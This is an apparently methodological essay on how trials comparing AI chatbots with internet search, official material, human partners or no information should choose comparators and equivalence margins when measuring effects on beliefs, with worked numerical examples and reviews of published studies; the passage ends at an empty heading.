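# Choosing comparison conditions and equivalence margins when testing how AI affects beliefs

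## What the claim "no worse than search" asserts

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and some of the answers are false. To find out whether those errors leave people more misinformed, researchers run randomised trials. They assign participants at random either to consult a chatbot or to do something else, then compare what the two groups believe. The alternative activity is called the comparator, and it is often ordinary internet search. For example, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) concluded that conversations with AI raise political knowledge "to the same extent as self-directed internet search".

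Readers could take "no worse than search" to mean that chatbots are good for political knowledge, that they are nearly as good as search, that they do no added harm, or that chatbots and search are interchangeable. These claims need different evidence, and a trial can support one without settling the others. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago in trials that compared a new drug with an existing one instead of a placebo, and most of the vocabulary below comes from medical statistics.

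### How a trial estimates an effect on beliefs

A participant might rate her agreement with a false statement about immigration at 3 on a 7-point scale after twenty minutes with a chatbot, but at 4 after twenty minutes with a search engine. For her, the effect of the chatbot relative to search is −1. Nobody can observe this effect, because she can spend the twenty minutes only once. A randomised trial estimates the average effect across participants instead. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the condition, so the difference between their average ratings estimates the average of the individual effects. An average effect of zero is therefore compatible with a chatbot that corrects some people and misleads just as many others.

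Most trials measure beliefs before and after the intervention. The first measurement accounts for some of the variation between people and so makes the estimate more precise, but the change between the two measurements is not itself an effect of the chatbot. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), an analysis of political conversations with a chatbot in the United States and India, defines knowledge gain as the score after the conversation minus the score before it. This measure can help show which conversations are associated with more learning, but not how the chatbot compares with search. Participants might have gained as much by searching, or gained a little just from seeing the same questions twice, so a claim about search requires a comparison group that searched.

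Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a chatbot condition, not the effect of the conversation's content. In their example, a chatbot is instructed to be uncivil. A therapist steers it back to politeness and an internet troll trades insults with it, so they have very different conversations because of who they are. The same holds for search, where each participant picks the queries and the links. The effect of assignment is close to the right quantity for learning what happens when people use one tool instead of the other, but it does not explain the result. If the two groups have equal outcomes, that alone does not show that the chatbot's answers were as accurate as the web pages.

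Studies measure knowledge, belief in false statements, attitudes, behaviour and trust. Comparisons with search most often measure knowledge, using quiz questions or agreement ratings for true and false statements. Belief in false statements deserves a separate score, because a confident source may raise agreement with true and false statements alike. Attitudes are opinions on what should be done. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes experiments on attitudes with more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 political issues. Some trials also measure behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examines whether people sign real petitions, and its comparison condition is a chat on a neutral topic such as recycling. Trust may mean trust in institutions, experts and media, or trust in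 AI itself. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) measured trust in AI before and after a chatbot tried to change participants' minds.

"No worse" assumes that one direction of change is worse than the other. More belief in false statements is clearly worse. For attitudes, the worse direction is usually unclear, and a trial should not score a shift to the left or to the right as an improvement. Trust raises a different problem, because more trust is good only when the source deserves it.

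Trials use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised difference, *d*. This is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

*d* = (average in the AI group − average in the comparator group) / pooled standard deviation

"Pooled" means that the two groups' spreads are combined into one figure. Suppose agreement with a set of false statements averages 3.20 among chatbot users and 3.05 among searchers, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then *d* = 0.15 / 1.5 = 0.10. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of the chatbot group score above the searchers' average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. In a more uniform sample, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same 0.15-point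 difference gives *d* = 0.15, so the difference in belief that a given *d* represents depends on how much scores vary in the sample.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimate from a finite sample as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. Three conclusions that people confuse in conversation correspond to three positions of this interval. The definitions here follow the *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union. In these definitions, higher scores are better and the difference is the new treatment minus the comparator.

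- Superiority: the whole interval lies above zero.
- Non-inferiority: the whole interval lies above −Δ, where Δ (delta) is the margin, the largest difference that the researchers will tolerate, fixed before they see the data.
- Equivalence: the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

The agency's draft puts the probability of a false conclusion at 2.5% under each rule. When higher scores are worse, as with belief in false statements, the signs reverse, and non-inferiority requires the whole interval to lie below +Δ.

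*Through the looking glass* explains that only an infinite sample could show exact equality. Non-inferiority trials therefore set a margin, Δ. "Non-inferior" means "not worse by more than Δ", rather than simply "not worse", so readers need to know Δ to understand what the trial found.

The margin also changes where the burden of proof falls. An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that the two conditions do not differ and rejects it if the data are improbable enough under that hypothesis. A non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that the new condition is worse by at least Δ, and the data must be strong enough to reject that. If the data are too weak to reject either hypothesis, the significance test ends with "no significant difference", which sounds reassuring, while the non-inferiority test ends with "non-inferiority not shown".

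As an illustration, three invented trials each compare a chatbot with search on a knowledge score, in standardised units, with a margin of 0.10. Negative numbers mean that chatbot users know less.

| Trial | People per group | Estimate | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | about 120 | −0.02 | −0.27 to 0.23 | No | No | No |
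| Large | about 2,100 | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.04 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Very large | about 4,800 | −0.05 | −0.09 to −0.01 | Yes, chatbot worse | Yes | Yes |

The small and large trials have the same estimate, and the difference is not significant in either, but only the large trial shows equivalence. We learn very little from the small trial, because its data are compatible with chatbot users finishing a quarter of a standard deviation behind, well past the margin, or almost as far ahead. If "no significant difference" were enough to establish equivalence, recruiting fewer people would make equivalence easier to establish.

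The very large trial, by contrast, detects a real deficit and also shows that it is smaller than the 0.10 margin the researchers had agreed to tolerate. These findings are compatible, so both "chatbots worse than search" and "chatbots equivalent to search" would be accurate headlines. Which one matters depends on whether 0.10 was a sensible margin.

Researchers have long misread non-significant results as evidence of no difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered this a far greater problem than overrating significant results. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a survey by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 (67%), the claim followed a non-significant test for superiority, and only 23% used a suitable test with a boundary set in advance. David Eisner, a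 physiologist at Manchester and co-author of a recent paper on equivalence testing, says in a University of Oxford news item about the paper that people still frequently read a non-significant finding as proof that nothing happened.

*Overcoming Addictions, a Web-Based Application, and SMART Recovery* reports a trial that tested a "no worse than" claim properly. It compared problem drinkers using a mutual-help programme alone with others using the same programme plus a web application. No outcome differed significantly between the groups (every *P* value was above 0.15), but the investigators also set a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, half of what they thought might matter clinically. On one drinking measure, this came to 3.12 points. The group with the application improved by 3.32 points less than the other, with an interval from −11.78 to 5.13. Because the interval extends well below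 −3.12, the trial did not show non-inferiority on that measure, even though the difference was not significant.

That was a 90% interval, which is common in this kind of testing and easier to fit inside a margin than a 95% interval from the same data. The European draft specifies 95%. A narrow interval is also not enough by itself, because a carelessly run trial can make two different conditions look alike. Such a trial lacks what the agency calls assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if one exists.

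### Four objectives, restated for beliefs

The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* also distinguishes between the purposes of such comparisons. It is meant to replace two older documents, one from 2000 on switching between superiority and non-inferiority and one from 2005 on choosing the margin. Public consultation ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 May 2026. In August 2026 the guideline's page was still labelled "Draft: consultation closed", and the agency's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) lists the guideline as an ongoing activity with no completion date. There appears to be no final version yet, so the details could still change.

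According to the agency, the typical objective of a non-inferiority trial is to show absolute efficacy, meaning that the new drug is better than placebo or no treatment. The new drug need not be as good as the existing one. Researchers compare the two because withholding an effective treatment from patients would be unethical, and they then infer how the new drug would have done against a placebo, even though nobody in the trial took one. For beliefs, the equivalent aim is to show that people who consult a chatbot end up knowing more than if they had looked nothing up. Researchers would infer this from the comparison with search and what is already known about the effects of search.

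Relative efficacy is more demanding. The new drug must not fall short of the existing one by more than a clinically acceptable amount, and the agency expects proof of this when losing part of the old drug's benefit would cause serious or irreversible harm. In a study of beliefs, chatbot users must learn nearly as much as people who search. An election authority deciding whether to send voters to a chatbot instead of a search page would want this assurance. A chatbot that teaches people a little but leaves them well behind those who searched has absolute but not relative efficacy.

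Non-inferior safety means that a new drug does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. For a chatbot, the counterpart of an adverse reaction is coming to believe something false. The claim is then that the chatbot does not raise belief in false statements by more than a stated amount compared with search, or compared with no research at all, which is a different claim. Safety also needs its own test, because a chatbot could improve the average knowledge score while leading users to believe a few particular falsehoods, much as an effective drug can have side effects.

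The remaining objective, equivalence, is to test whether two active treatments are similar enough to count as the same. In medicine, it is used mostly for biosimilars, near-copies of existing biological drugs. It suits belief outcomes for which neither direction of change is better. For example, if the concern is that chatbots shift political attitudes relative to search, a trial has to rule out a shift in either direction.

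"No worse than search" could express relative efficacy if the outcome is what people learned, or non-inferior safety if the outcome is what they got wrong. "To the same extent as search" is a claim of equivalence. The AI Security Institute, which was behind the British trial, makes a claim of absolute benefit when it writes in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". Support for that claim has to come from a different comparison within the trial, between topics that participants researched and topics that they did not.

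### Why a relative claim is silent about absolute safety

The link between the two kinds of claim is a sum:

(AI − nothing) = (AI − search) + (search − nothing)

A trial with two groups, chatbot and search, estimates only the first term on the right. Suppose it does this well and measures belief in false statements, where a positive difference is now bad. If the difference between chatbot and search is 0.00, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and the margin is 0.10, the chatbot is both non-inferior and equivalent to search by the definitions above.

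Now suppose that search lowers false belief by 0.20 compared with looking nothing up. The chatbot then lowers it by about 0.20 too, which is good news. But if the prominent search results on these topics are misleading and search *raises* false belief by 0.20, the chatbot also raises it by about 0.20. The trial's data, interval and conclusion are the same in both cases. Even if search helps, the chatbot may not. If search lowers false belief by only 0.04, the trial doesn't rule out a chatbot that raises it by 0.01.

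So a finding that AI is no worse than search can't show whether AI is safe in absolute terms without an estimate of search's own effect. For drugs, the agency wants robust evidence that the comparator works and a sufficiently precise estimate of how well, usually from earlier placebo-controlled trials. It regards a three-group trial, with the new drug, the old drug and a placebo, as scientifically the best design, but leaving patients untreated raises ethical problems. Those problems seem much smaller in studies of beliefs, where the third group consists of volunteers who go without information for half an hour.

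Even then, an "absolute" effect is only the change relative to doing nothing, and people who do nothing may already hold many false beliefs. A chatbot that leaves a widespread error unchanged has an absolute effect of zero. Whether that is acceptable is a judgment that an interval cannot settle. The agency's position on drugs is similar, in that meeting the margin does not automatically lead to a favourable decision on benefit and risk.

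## Choosing the comparison condition

AI's effect on beliefs can have one sign when compared with search and the opposite sign when compared with doing nothing, so researchers have to decide which comparison they need before they recruit anybody. Researchers in behavioural medicine have long argued about how to choose a comparator, because a talking therapy has no obvious placebo. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health convened an expert panel on the problem. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) reports the panel's main conclusion that the best comparator is the one that best serves the trial's primary purpose. The panel also noticed that many disputes over comparators are really disputes over purpose, and that changing the comparator to satisfy a critic can leave a trial unable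 to answer its original question.

The panel grouped comparators by what researchers want to know: whether an intervention works at all, how well it works compared with a realistic alternative, or how and why it works. It also named properties that conflict with each other. A relevant comparator corresponds to something people use, and a uniform one is the same for every participant. A formidable one produces a large change of its own, which makes it hard to beat and, in a non-inferiority trial, hard to match. Internet search is highly relevant but far from uniform, since participants choose different queries and pages.

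### Nothing, and tasks that stand in for nothing

The simplest comparison condition gives participants no information. They answer the questions twice, with no task in between. This is enough to find out whether using a chatbot changes beliefs at all. Both groups answer the same questions over the same period, so the comparison removes the effects of repeated testing and of time passing. But it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's facts from the effects of time spent thinking about the subject, the novelty of the tool, and participants' guesses about what the researchers hope to find. It also can't show whether the chatbot changed beliefs more than a leaflet would have.

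A no-information control is sometimes called "usual care". *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reports a trial in which a chatbot sent South Asian participants prewritten messages about vaccines. The control group received usual care, which meant help with employment and legal matters, translation, and social events at ethnic minority centres. For a study of beliefs about vaccines, this is close to a no-information control.

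A control chat on an unrelated topic controls for more than an activity without AI does. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, to debate cats versus dogs with a chatbot that had no political identity, or to play the video game Space Invaders. Participants then rated their warmth toward Republicans from 0 to 100. The averages were 29.2 after the political chat, 17.0 after the cats-and-dogs chat, and 17.1 after the game, so the political chat's advantage was *d* = 0.58 over the other chat and 0.59 over the game. The game controls for being occupied, and the cats-and-dogs chat also controls for the experience of conversing with an AI. Because these two groups had nearly the same average, the political content probably accounts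 for most of the effect. If the groups were about equal in size, though, the confidence interval for the difference between them runs from roughly *d* = −0.2 to 0.2, so chatting with an AI could still have a small effect regardless of topic.

The paper calls both of these conditions "active controls" because participants do something in them. In drug trials, an active comparator is one that itself affects the outcome, and by that standard the cats-versus-dogs condition is closer to a placebo. With a placebo-like comparator, nobody can tell whether the AI was needed, because a newspaper interview with a moderate Republican might have warmed participants just as much.

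People who construct arguments may persuade themselves, and if the comparison group does nothing, that effect would be attributed to the chatbot. Giving the comparison group a demanding task without AI controls for the effort. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view of a political issue, either with a chatbot or alone in an essay. Among those who defended their own view, the chatbot group moved further toward the opposite side than the essay writers did (*d* = 0.43) and felt more empathy with that side in the moment (*d* = 0.74). Among those who argued against their own view, the chatbot group's opinions did not shift more than the essay writers' did, and the chatbot group ended up with less empathy than the essay writers (*d* = 0.53). This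 is plausible because people who write an essay for the other side have to think up its arguments themselves.

However, only 58 of the 527 participants wrote essays. If they were split evenly between the two sides of the argument, each comparison is uncertain by about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The larger effects are bigger than that, but finding no effect on opinions is weak evidence that the chatbot and the essay were equally persuasive.

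### The same information in another form

Static text is the natural comparison when a study tests the effect of the format rather than the facts. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered only from California's official voter guide. Shortly before the November 2024 election, they randomly assigned 1,463 California voters to use either the chatbot or the same guide as a web page. Each participant studied one of three ballot measures and took a five-question quiz that paid 20 cents per correct answer.

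On basic questions, whose answers were on the first page or two of the guide, both groups got roughly 82% right. On in-depth questions, the guide group got 75.7% right and the chatbot group 89.4%. Chatbot users were also much less likely to be sure of a wrong answer. The chatbot gave people a quicker way to find the relevant paragraph, but both groups drew on the same document, so its advantage cannot have come from a better source.

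Participants had the guide or the chatbot open while they answered, so the quiz measured how well they could look things up, which is not quite the same as measuring what they come to believe. About a week later, 1,169 of them took a similar quiz without either tool, and the average scores did not differ. Confining the chatbot to the guide also removed one of the main ways a general-purpose chatbot could misinform voters. Some voters would not otherwise have read the guide. About 89% of participants reported receiving it, but only 54% of those said they usually or always read it.

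Official material can be harder to outperform, because professionals may have written it to change the outcome that the trial measures. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children, as far as the parents knew, had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. One group received no message, and another read about 600 words of their own government's vaccine material. The other two groups talked to chatbots instructed to encourage vaccination. One chatbot used its normal style, and the other was limited to short, conversational messages. Reading and chatting each lasted at least three minutes.

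Compared with no message, the official material raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by *d* = 0.53, the normal chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the official material still had a detectable effect (0.17). If the trial had compared the chatbots only with no message, the immediate results would have looked like a success for them, but the comparison with the official material gives a health service little reason to switch. The trial does not show that the normal chatbot is as good as the material, though. The published intervals imply that the gap of 0.05 between them could be anything from about 0.22 in favour of the material to 0.12 in favour of the chatbot, which would not establish non-inferiority with a margin of 0.10.

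More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. About 19% in each gave no immediate answer on the main outcome, compared with 13% of those given the official material and 10% of those given no message. Those who dropped out were initially slightly more hesitant about vaccines. People who would quit a chatbot conversation may stay in a less demanding comparison condition, so the participants who remain are no longer comparable across the two groups.

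Sehgal and colleagues contrast their result with two other trials of HPV chatbots. In an American trial, the chatbot did better than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but parents spent substantially more time with the chatbot. In a Chinese trial, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), parents with two weeks of access to a chatbot were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccination than parents who received nothing. These trials differ in country, software and length of use, so the choice of comparator can't explain all of the disagreement. But when one group spends far longer on the subject, any difference in outcomes may reflect the extra time as well as the format.

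### Search, a person, or whatever people usually do

When the comparison condition is a search engine, both groups type in a question and judge what comes back, so they differ in the tool they use and the sources behind it. *Search or Chat? (2026)* describes a trial of this kind on debated topics, such as whether to ban bottled water. The researchers predicted that people using a chatbot would reason less critically than people using a search engine. In *Learning by Chatting? (2026)*, participants learned about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or a version of Google Search without AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results. The researchers wanted to compare the two ends of the spectrum from search to chat. Removing the summaries makes the contrast cleaner, but people who use Google at home may well see them.

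Comparing AI with search shows how the choice of tool affects the beliefs of people who would look the matter up anyway. It doesn't show how AI affects people who otherwise wouldn't have looked it up, because the researchers tell everyone in the comparison group to search.

A human comparator has the same problem, but more seriously. It is the right choice for testing whether a chatbot can replace a doctor, a canvasser or a friend, and it keeps the back-and-forth of conversation while changing the partner. But many people avoid talking to the human. In another experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues offered 608 partisans a choice between talking about immigration with a political opponent for three minutes and contemplating their own death for varying lengths of time. On average, participants found talking to a live opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, compared with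 5.06 minutes when the opponent was a chatbot. Some people who would discuss politics with a chatbot would therefore not have talked to a human opponent at all, and for them a trial against a human partner measures the loss of a conversation they would never have had.

The last option is to let the comparison group do whatever it normally does, which medical researchers call usual care. *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* (Turner, Huntley and colleagues, 2024) notes that usual care differs between patients, practitioners and sites, and changes over time. Standardising it gives more control but makes the trial less like everyday practice, and the paper reports that no guidance exists on how to decide what usual care should include. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) let participants consult any source they liked, which was more realistic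 than a fixed set of sources but gave less control. Chatbots and AI summaries can give different people different answers, and the summaries change often.

People's usual sources of information now include AI. If the comparison group uses its usual sources and the researchers don't block chatbots, that group will also use some AI, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

### What AI use displaces

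Despite these difficulties, the usual mix is the comparator closest to what most policy questions need. If a government wants to know how the spread of chatbots changes what citizens believe, it needs to know what users would have done, read or believed if the AI had not been available (the counterfactual baseline). Researchers have to find out what that baseline is, even though they choose the comparator themselves.

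Economists have worked this out most fully for preschools. Head Start is an American programme for poor children, and a large trial that offered places by lottery found small gains in test scores that soon faded. Many commentators concluded that the programme did not work. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, pointed out that about a third of the control group attended other preschools. In the first year, an offer of a place raised attendance at Head Start by about 69 percentage points and lowered attendance at other preschools by about 23. Dividing 23 by 69 gives roughly 34%, the share of children whom the offer drew away from another preschool. The others came from care at home. The trial's estimate for the children who took up an offer is therefore a weighted average:

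effect of Head Start = 0.34 × (Head Start − other preschool) + 0.66 × (Head Start − home care)

Kline and Walters estimate that the first effect is too small to distinguish from zero and the second is large. They argue that the weighted average is the relevant quantity for a government considering more places, provided that the other preschools are not full and the new places attract children from the same mix of alternatives.

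The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. The numbers below are invented and show effects in standard deviations relative to doing nothing. "False belief" means agreement with a few false statements that circulate widely online.

| | Share of AI users who would otherwise do this | Gain in overall accuracy | Rise in false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Ask a person | 20% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
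| Nothing | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted mix | 100% | 0.145 | 0.044 |
| Use AI | | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The accuracy of the mix is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.145. AI is therefore 0.03 worse than search but 0.075 better than what it displaces, because half of its users would not have searched. If the other two groups keep their relative sizes, AI use lowers overall accuracy only when more than about 86% of users would have searched.

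The effect on false belief goes the other way. AI raises it by 0.02 less than search does, so a trial against search would count the chatbot as an improvement, but AI raises it by 0.016 more than the mix does. People who would have done nothing would not have seen the false statements, and some of them now see them through the chatbot. A chatbot can therefore be less misleading than search and still leave its users believing more falsehoods than they would have believed without it.

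This calculation assumes that AI has the same effect on everyone. People who would otherwise have looked nothing up may also pay less attention to the chatbot. If they gain 0.05 in accuracy instead of 0.22, the overall advantage falls from 0.075 to 0.024. The shares also depend on the decision. When an election office replaces the search box on its website with a chatbot, nearly everyone affected would otherwise have used it, so search makes up nearly all of the baseline.

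### Measuring displacement

The easiest way to find out what people would have done without AI is to ask them. *West Health's Millions of Americans Now Consult AI (2026)* reports a survey of 5,660 American adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 14% said they had not seen a healthcare provider they would otherwise have seen, and 84% still saw one. More than half used AI for research before or after an appointment. Most of these users, then, consulted AI in addition to seeing a provider, although it may well have replaced a web search. The answers also depend on how well people can judge what they would have done without AI.

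Questions about which sources people use are easier to answer but less helpful. TribLive reports a survey by the health-policy organisation KFF in which about 80% of respondents had consulted a clinician for medical advice in the past year, 68% a search engine, 32% AI and 29% social media. These figures add up to more than 200%, so they can't be used directly as each source's share of a mix. YouGov asked Americans where they turn first for health information, and the most common answers were search engines and healthcare professionals. Shares of first sources can in principle add up to 100%, but people who take up AI may have different habits from Americans as a whole.

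Usage logs record what people do rather than what they remember doing. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed the desktop browsing of 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household began using ChatGPT, its weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, then fell, and after 20 to 30 weeks were down by about 39% of their earlier average. But households choose when to adopt ChatGPT, and may do so when their need for information is changing anyway. Shi, Gu and Zhu therefore also examined a date that OpenAI chose, 5 February 2025, when people without an account gained access to ChatGPT's web search. They detected no overall change in conventional searching, but it fell by 35.8% among households that had searched little before.

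Other log studies also disagree. *The Household Impact of Generative AI (2026)* finds that households spend less of their browsing time on search-related websites after they adopt ChatGPT. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem (2026)* cites one earlier study in which adoption cut searches by roughly 20% and another in which adopters visited a wider range of websites. A fall in searches does not show what share of AI use replaced searching, because logs do not record which questions people would otherwise have asked a colleague or dropped. Logs do show that the pages behind the answers lose readers. Shi and colleagues found that a visit to an outside website accompanied 31.1% of Google queries but only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions.

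Trials can change people's access to AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, for either two weeks or one day. In 7.7% of the written comments on how their social lives had changed, participants in the two-week group mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. That figure is probably a lower limit on how many did so, because nobody had to mention it. The study measured loneliness, not knowledge, but researchers could use the same design to record where people take their questions when they can't use a chatbot. The results would apply only to existing users willing to give up AI for $40 a week, who may have lost habits that people who never adopted AI still have.

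A trial that *gives* access comes closest to the Head Start lottery. Researchers would offer an AI tool to a random half of a group of non-users, log every source that both halves consult, and divide the fall in use of each alternative by the rise in AI use. *BallotBot* provides some evidence on the "nothing" share. At the end of the survey, participants could open the same kind of source for the ballot measures they had not studied. In the guide group, 6.8% did so, and the rate in the chatbot group was 4.8 percentage points higher. The additional readers looked at something they would probably have skipped, rather than giving up the guide for the chatbot.

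### What assignment to a conversation identifies

The therapist and the troll in the example from Fresh and Shin had the same assignment but different conversations. Their paper separates the effect of assignment from the effects of the opening message, a particular later message, a feature such as politeness, and the whole conversation. When researchers randomise which chatbot people get, the trial estimates the effect of deploying one system instead of another, averaged over the conversations each produces. Even this estimate requires each system to stay the same throughout the trial. If the company updates the model halfway through, or the chatbot learns from earlier participants, early and late participants receive different treatments.

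Comparing conversations is a risky way to explain why one condition did better. In the HPV trial, parents whose chatbots stressed the benefits to the community tended to end with higher intentions to vaccinate, while those whose chatbots dwelt on personal empathy tended to end with lower ones. But worried parents draw sympathetic replies from a chatbot and may be less likely to vaccinate whatever it writes, so this pattern doesn't show that empathy backfires. Similarly, voters who returned to BallotBot more often during the following week scored higher on the second quiz, but they may have been more interested in the election.

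Researchers have to randomise content to learn what effect it has. Fresh and Shin suggest letting a conversation run to a chosen point and then drawing the next message at random. For example, whenever a participant asks about side effects, the chatbot could include a link to its source in a random half of cases. The difference between the halves estimates the link's effect, but only for people who ask about side effects. Search trials could similarly randomise which results appear at the top of the page.

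### Matching the question to the comparator

Researchers can answer several of these questions in one trial if it has enough groups. The HPV trial, for example, used both no message and official material as comparison conditions.

| Question | Comparator | What it holds constant | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does using the AI change beliefs at all? | No information | Time passing, repeated questions | Whether facts, effort or attention did the work |
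| Does the content matter, beyond the experience of chatting? | A chat on an unrelated topic | Conversation, interface, novelty | Whether a source without AI would do as well |
| Does the AI add anything to hard thinking about the topic? | A demanding task without AI, such as an essay | Effort and subject | What the effort itself does to beliefs |
| Does a conversation convey the same facts better? | Static text with the same content | The source material | Errors that a chatbot would bring in from elsewhere |
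| Should an agency replace its material with a chatbot? | The official material | The subject, and the time if researchers match it | People who never read the material |
| Which tool should someone use who is going to look something up? | Search | The act of looking something up | Search's own effect, and people who would not have searched |
| Can the AI stand in for a doctor, a canvasser or a friend? | A human | Back-and-forth conversation | People who would avoid the human |
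| How does the availability of AI change its users' beliefs? | Their usual mix of sources, without AI | Each person's own habits | Which of the displaced sources accounts for the difference |

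## What search does to beliefs, and what now counts as search

Search is an obvious comparator because people relied on it before chatbots existed, and many authorities consider it a good habit. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* reports that in 2021 the US Surgeon General's office advised people to check health claims by typing them into a search engine. A chatbot no worse than search would probably make beliefs more accurate if searching reliably did so, but searching can also raise belief in false claims. In addition, a results page in 2026 often begins with an AI-written answer.

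### Searching to check the news

Nieman Lab's *Asking people to “do the research” on fake news stories* (2024) describes five experiments that Kevin Aslett and colleagues published in *Nature*. Participants judged whether news articles were true, and professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first experiment, 3,006 participants judged articles less than 48 hours old. Asking people to search online before judging raised the probability that they rated a false or misleading article as true by 19% in relative terms. If 30 in 100 people would have believed an article without searching, about 36 in 100 would believe it after searching.

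In three of the other experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. In one, with 4,252 participants, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. Belief also rose after searching for articles that were three to six months old, which gave fact-checkers time to debunk them, and for articles about Covid-19 in June 2020. These before-and-after designs can't separate the effect of searching from that of thinking again. The first and fifth experiments are stronger evidence because they had control groups that did not search.

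The fifth experiment also recorded what 1,677 participants searched for and what Google returned. Among people researching a false story, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the top results, compared with 15% of people researching a true one. The results depended heavily on the wording of the query. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable source, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered". Hardly any reliable sites use the full phrase, so searching for it leads to what researchers call a data void, where low-quality sources corroborate each other. About 9% of all queries were the article's headline or web address.

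Searching did not raise belief in false articles when the first ten links all came from highly rated sources, which suggests that low-quality results caused the increase in other cases. But participants wrote their own queries, and those with lower digital literacy tended to get worse results, so some of the difference may be due to who was searching rather than the results they saw.

Scientific American reports two criticisms from outside researchers. Danaë Metaxa pointed out that participants could not choose whether to search, so the experiments do not capture natural behaviour. Joel Breakstone noted that the fact-checkers sometimes disagreed, and that searching raised belief most for the articles they disagreed about. Some of those articles may have been confusing rather than plainly false. Metaxa's criticism matters less here, because a trial that uses search as its comparator also tells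 people to search.

There seems to be no direct replication yet. The closest follow-up, *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed the fifth experiment's search records. Of 765 queries about misleading articles, 354 (46.3%) came from people who ended up believing the article. People who correctly rejected it made slightly more queries on average (1.82 versus 1.53), and their queries borrowed fewer words from the headline. In a new study for the same paper, 200 Americans searched for information about fresh misleading articles, and 59% recognised the article as false while 31% believed it. Most participants saw a tip on how to search better, but the tips did not significantly improve the quality of their results. Everyone in this study searched, so it can't show whether searching made people's judgements better or worse.

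### Evidence that search helps

Other studies find that search corrects false beliefs. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* measured how credible 104 people found misleading videos before and after they searched for information about them. The average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9, about a third of a standard deviation. This is also a before-and-after comparison, and the viewers were already fairly sceptical before they searched. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, introduced in the first section, found that people who used search to research political topics learned about them.

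These findings are compatible with Aslett's. Elsweiler and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to answer a question correctly when search results were biased towards correct information, and less likely when results were biased towards incorrect information. Many reliable pages cover an established political or medical question, but the only pages about a false story from yesterday may come from people promoting it. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching raised belief in *true* stories from low-quality outlets. So search may make people more willing to believe whatever they look up, which helps when it is true.

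The effect of search therefore depends on a trial's topics. For established facts, a chatbot that matches search is probably teaching people something. For fresh rumours, a chatbot could match search and still leave people worse off than if they had looked nothing up. A trial that mixes the two may find a small average effect of search that is true of neither. Even a good estimate of search's effect is useful later only if search still works as well as it did, a condition medical statisticians call the constancy assumption.

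### PRECISION: a comparator with a doubtful safety record

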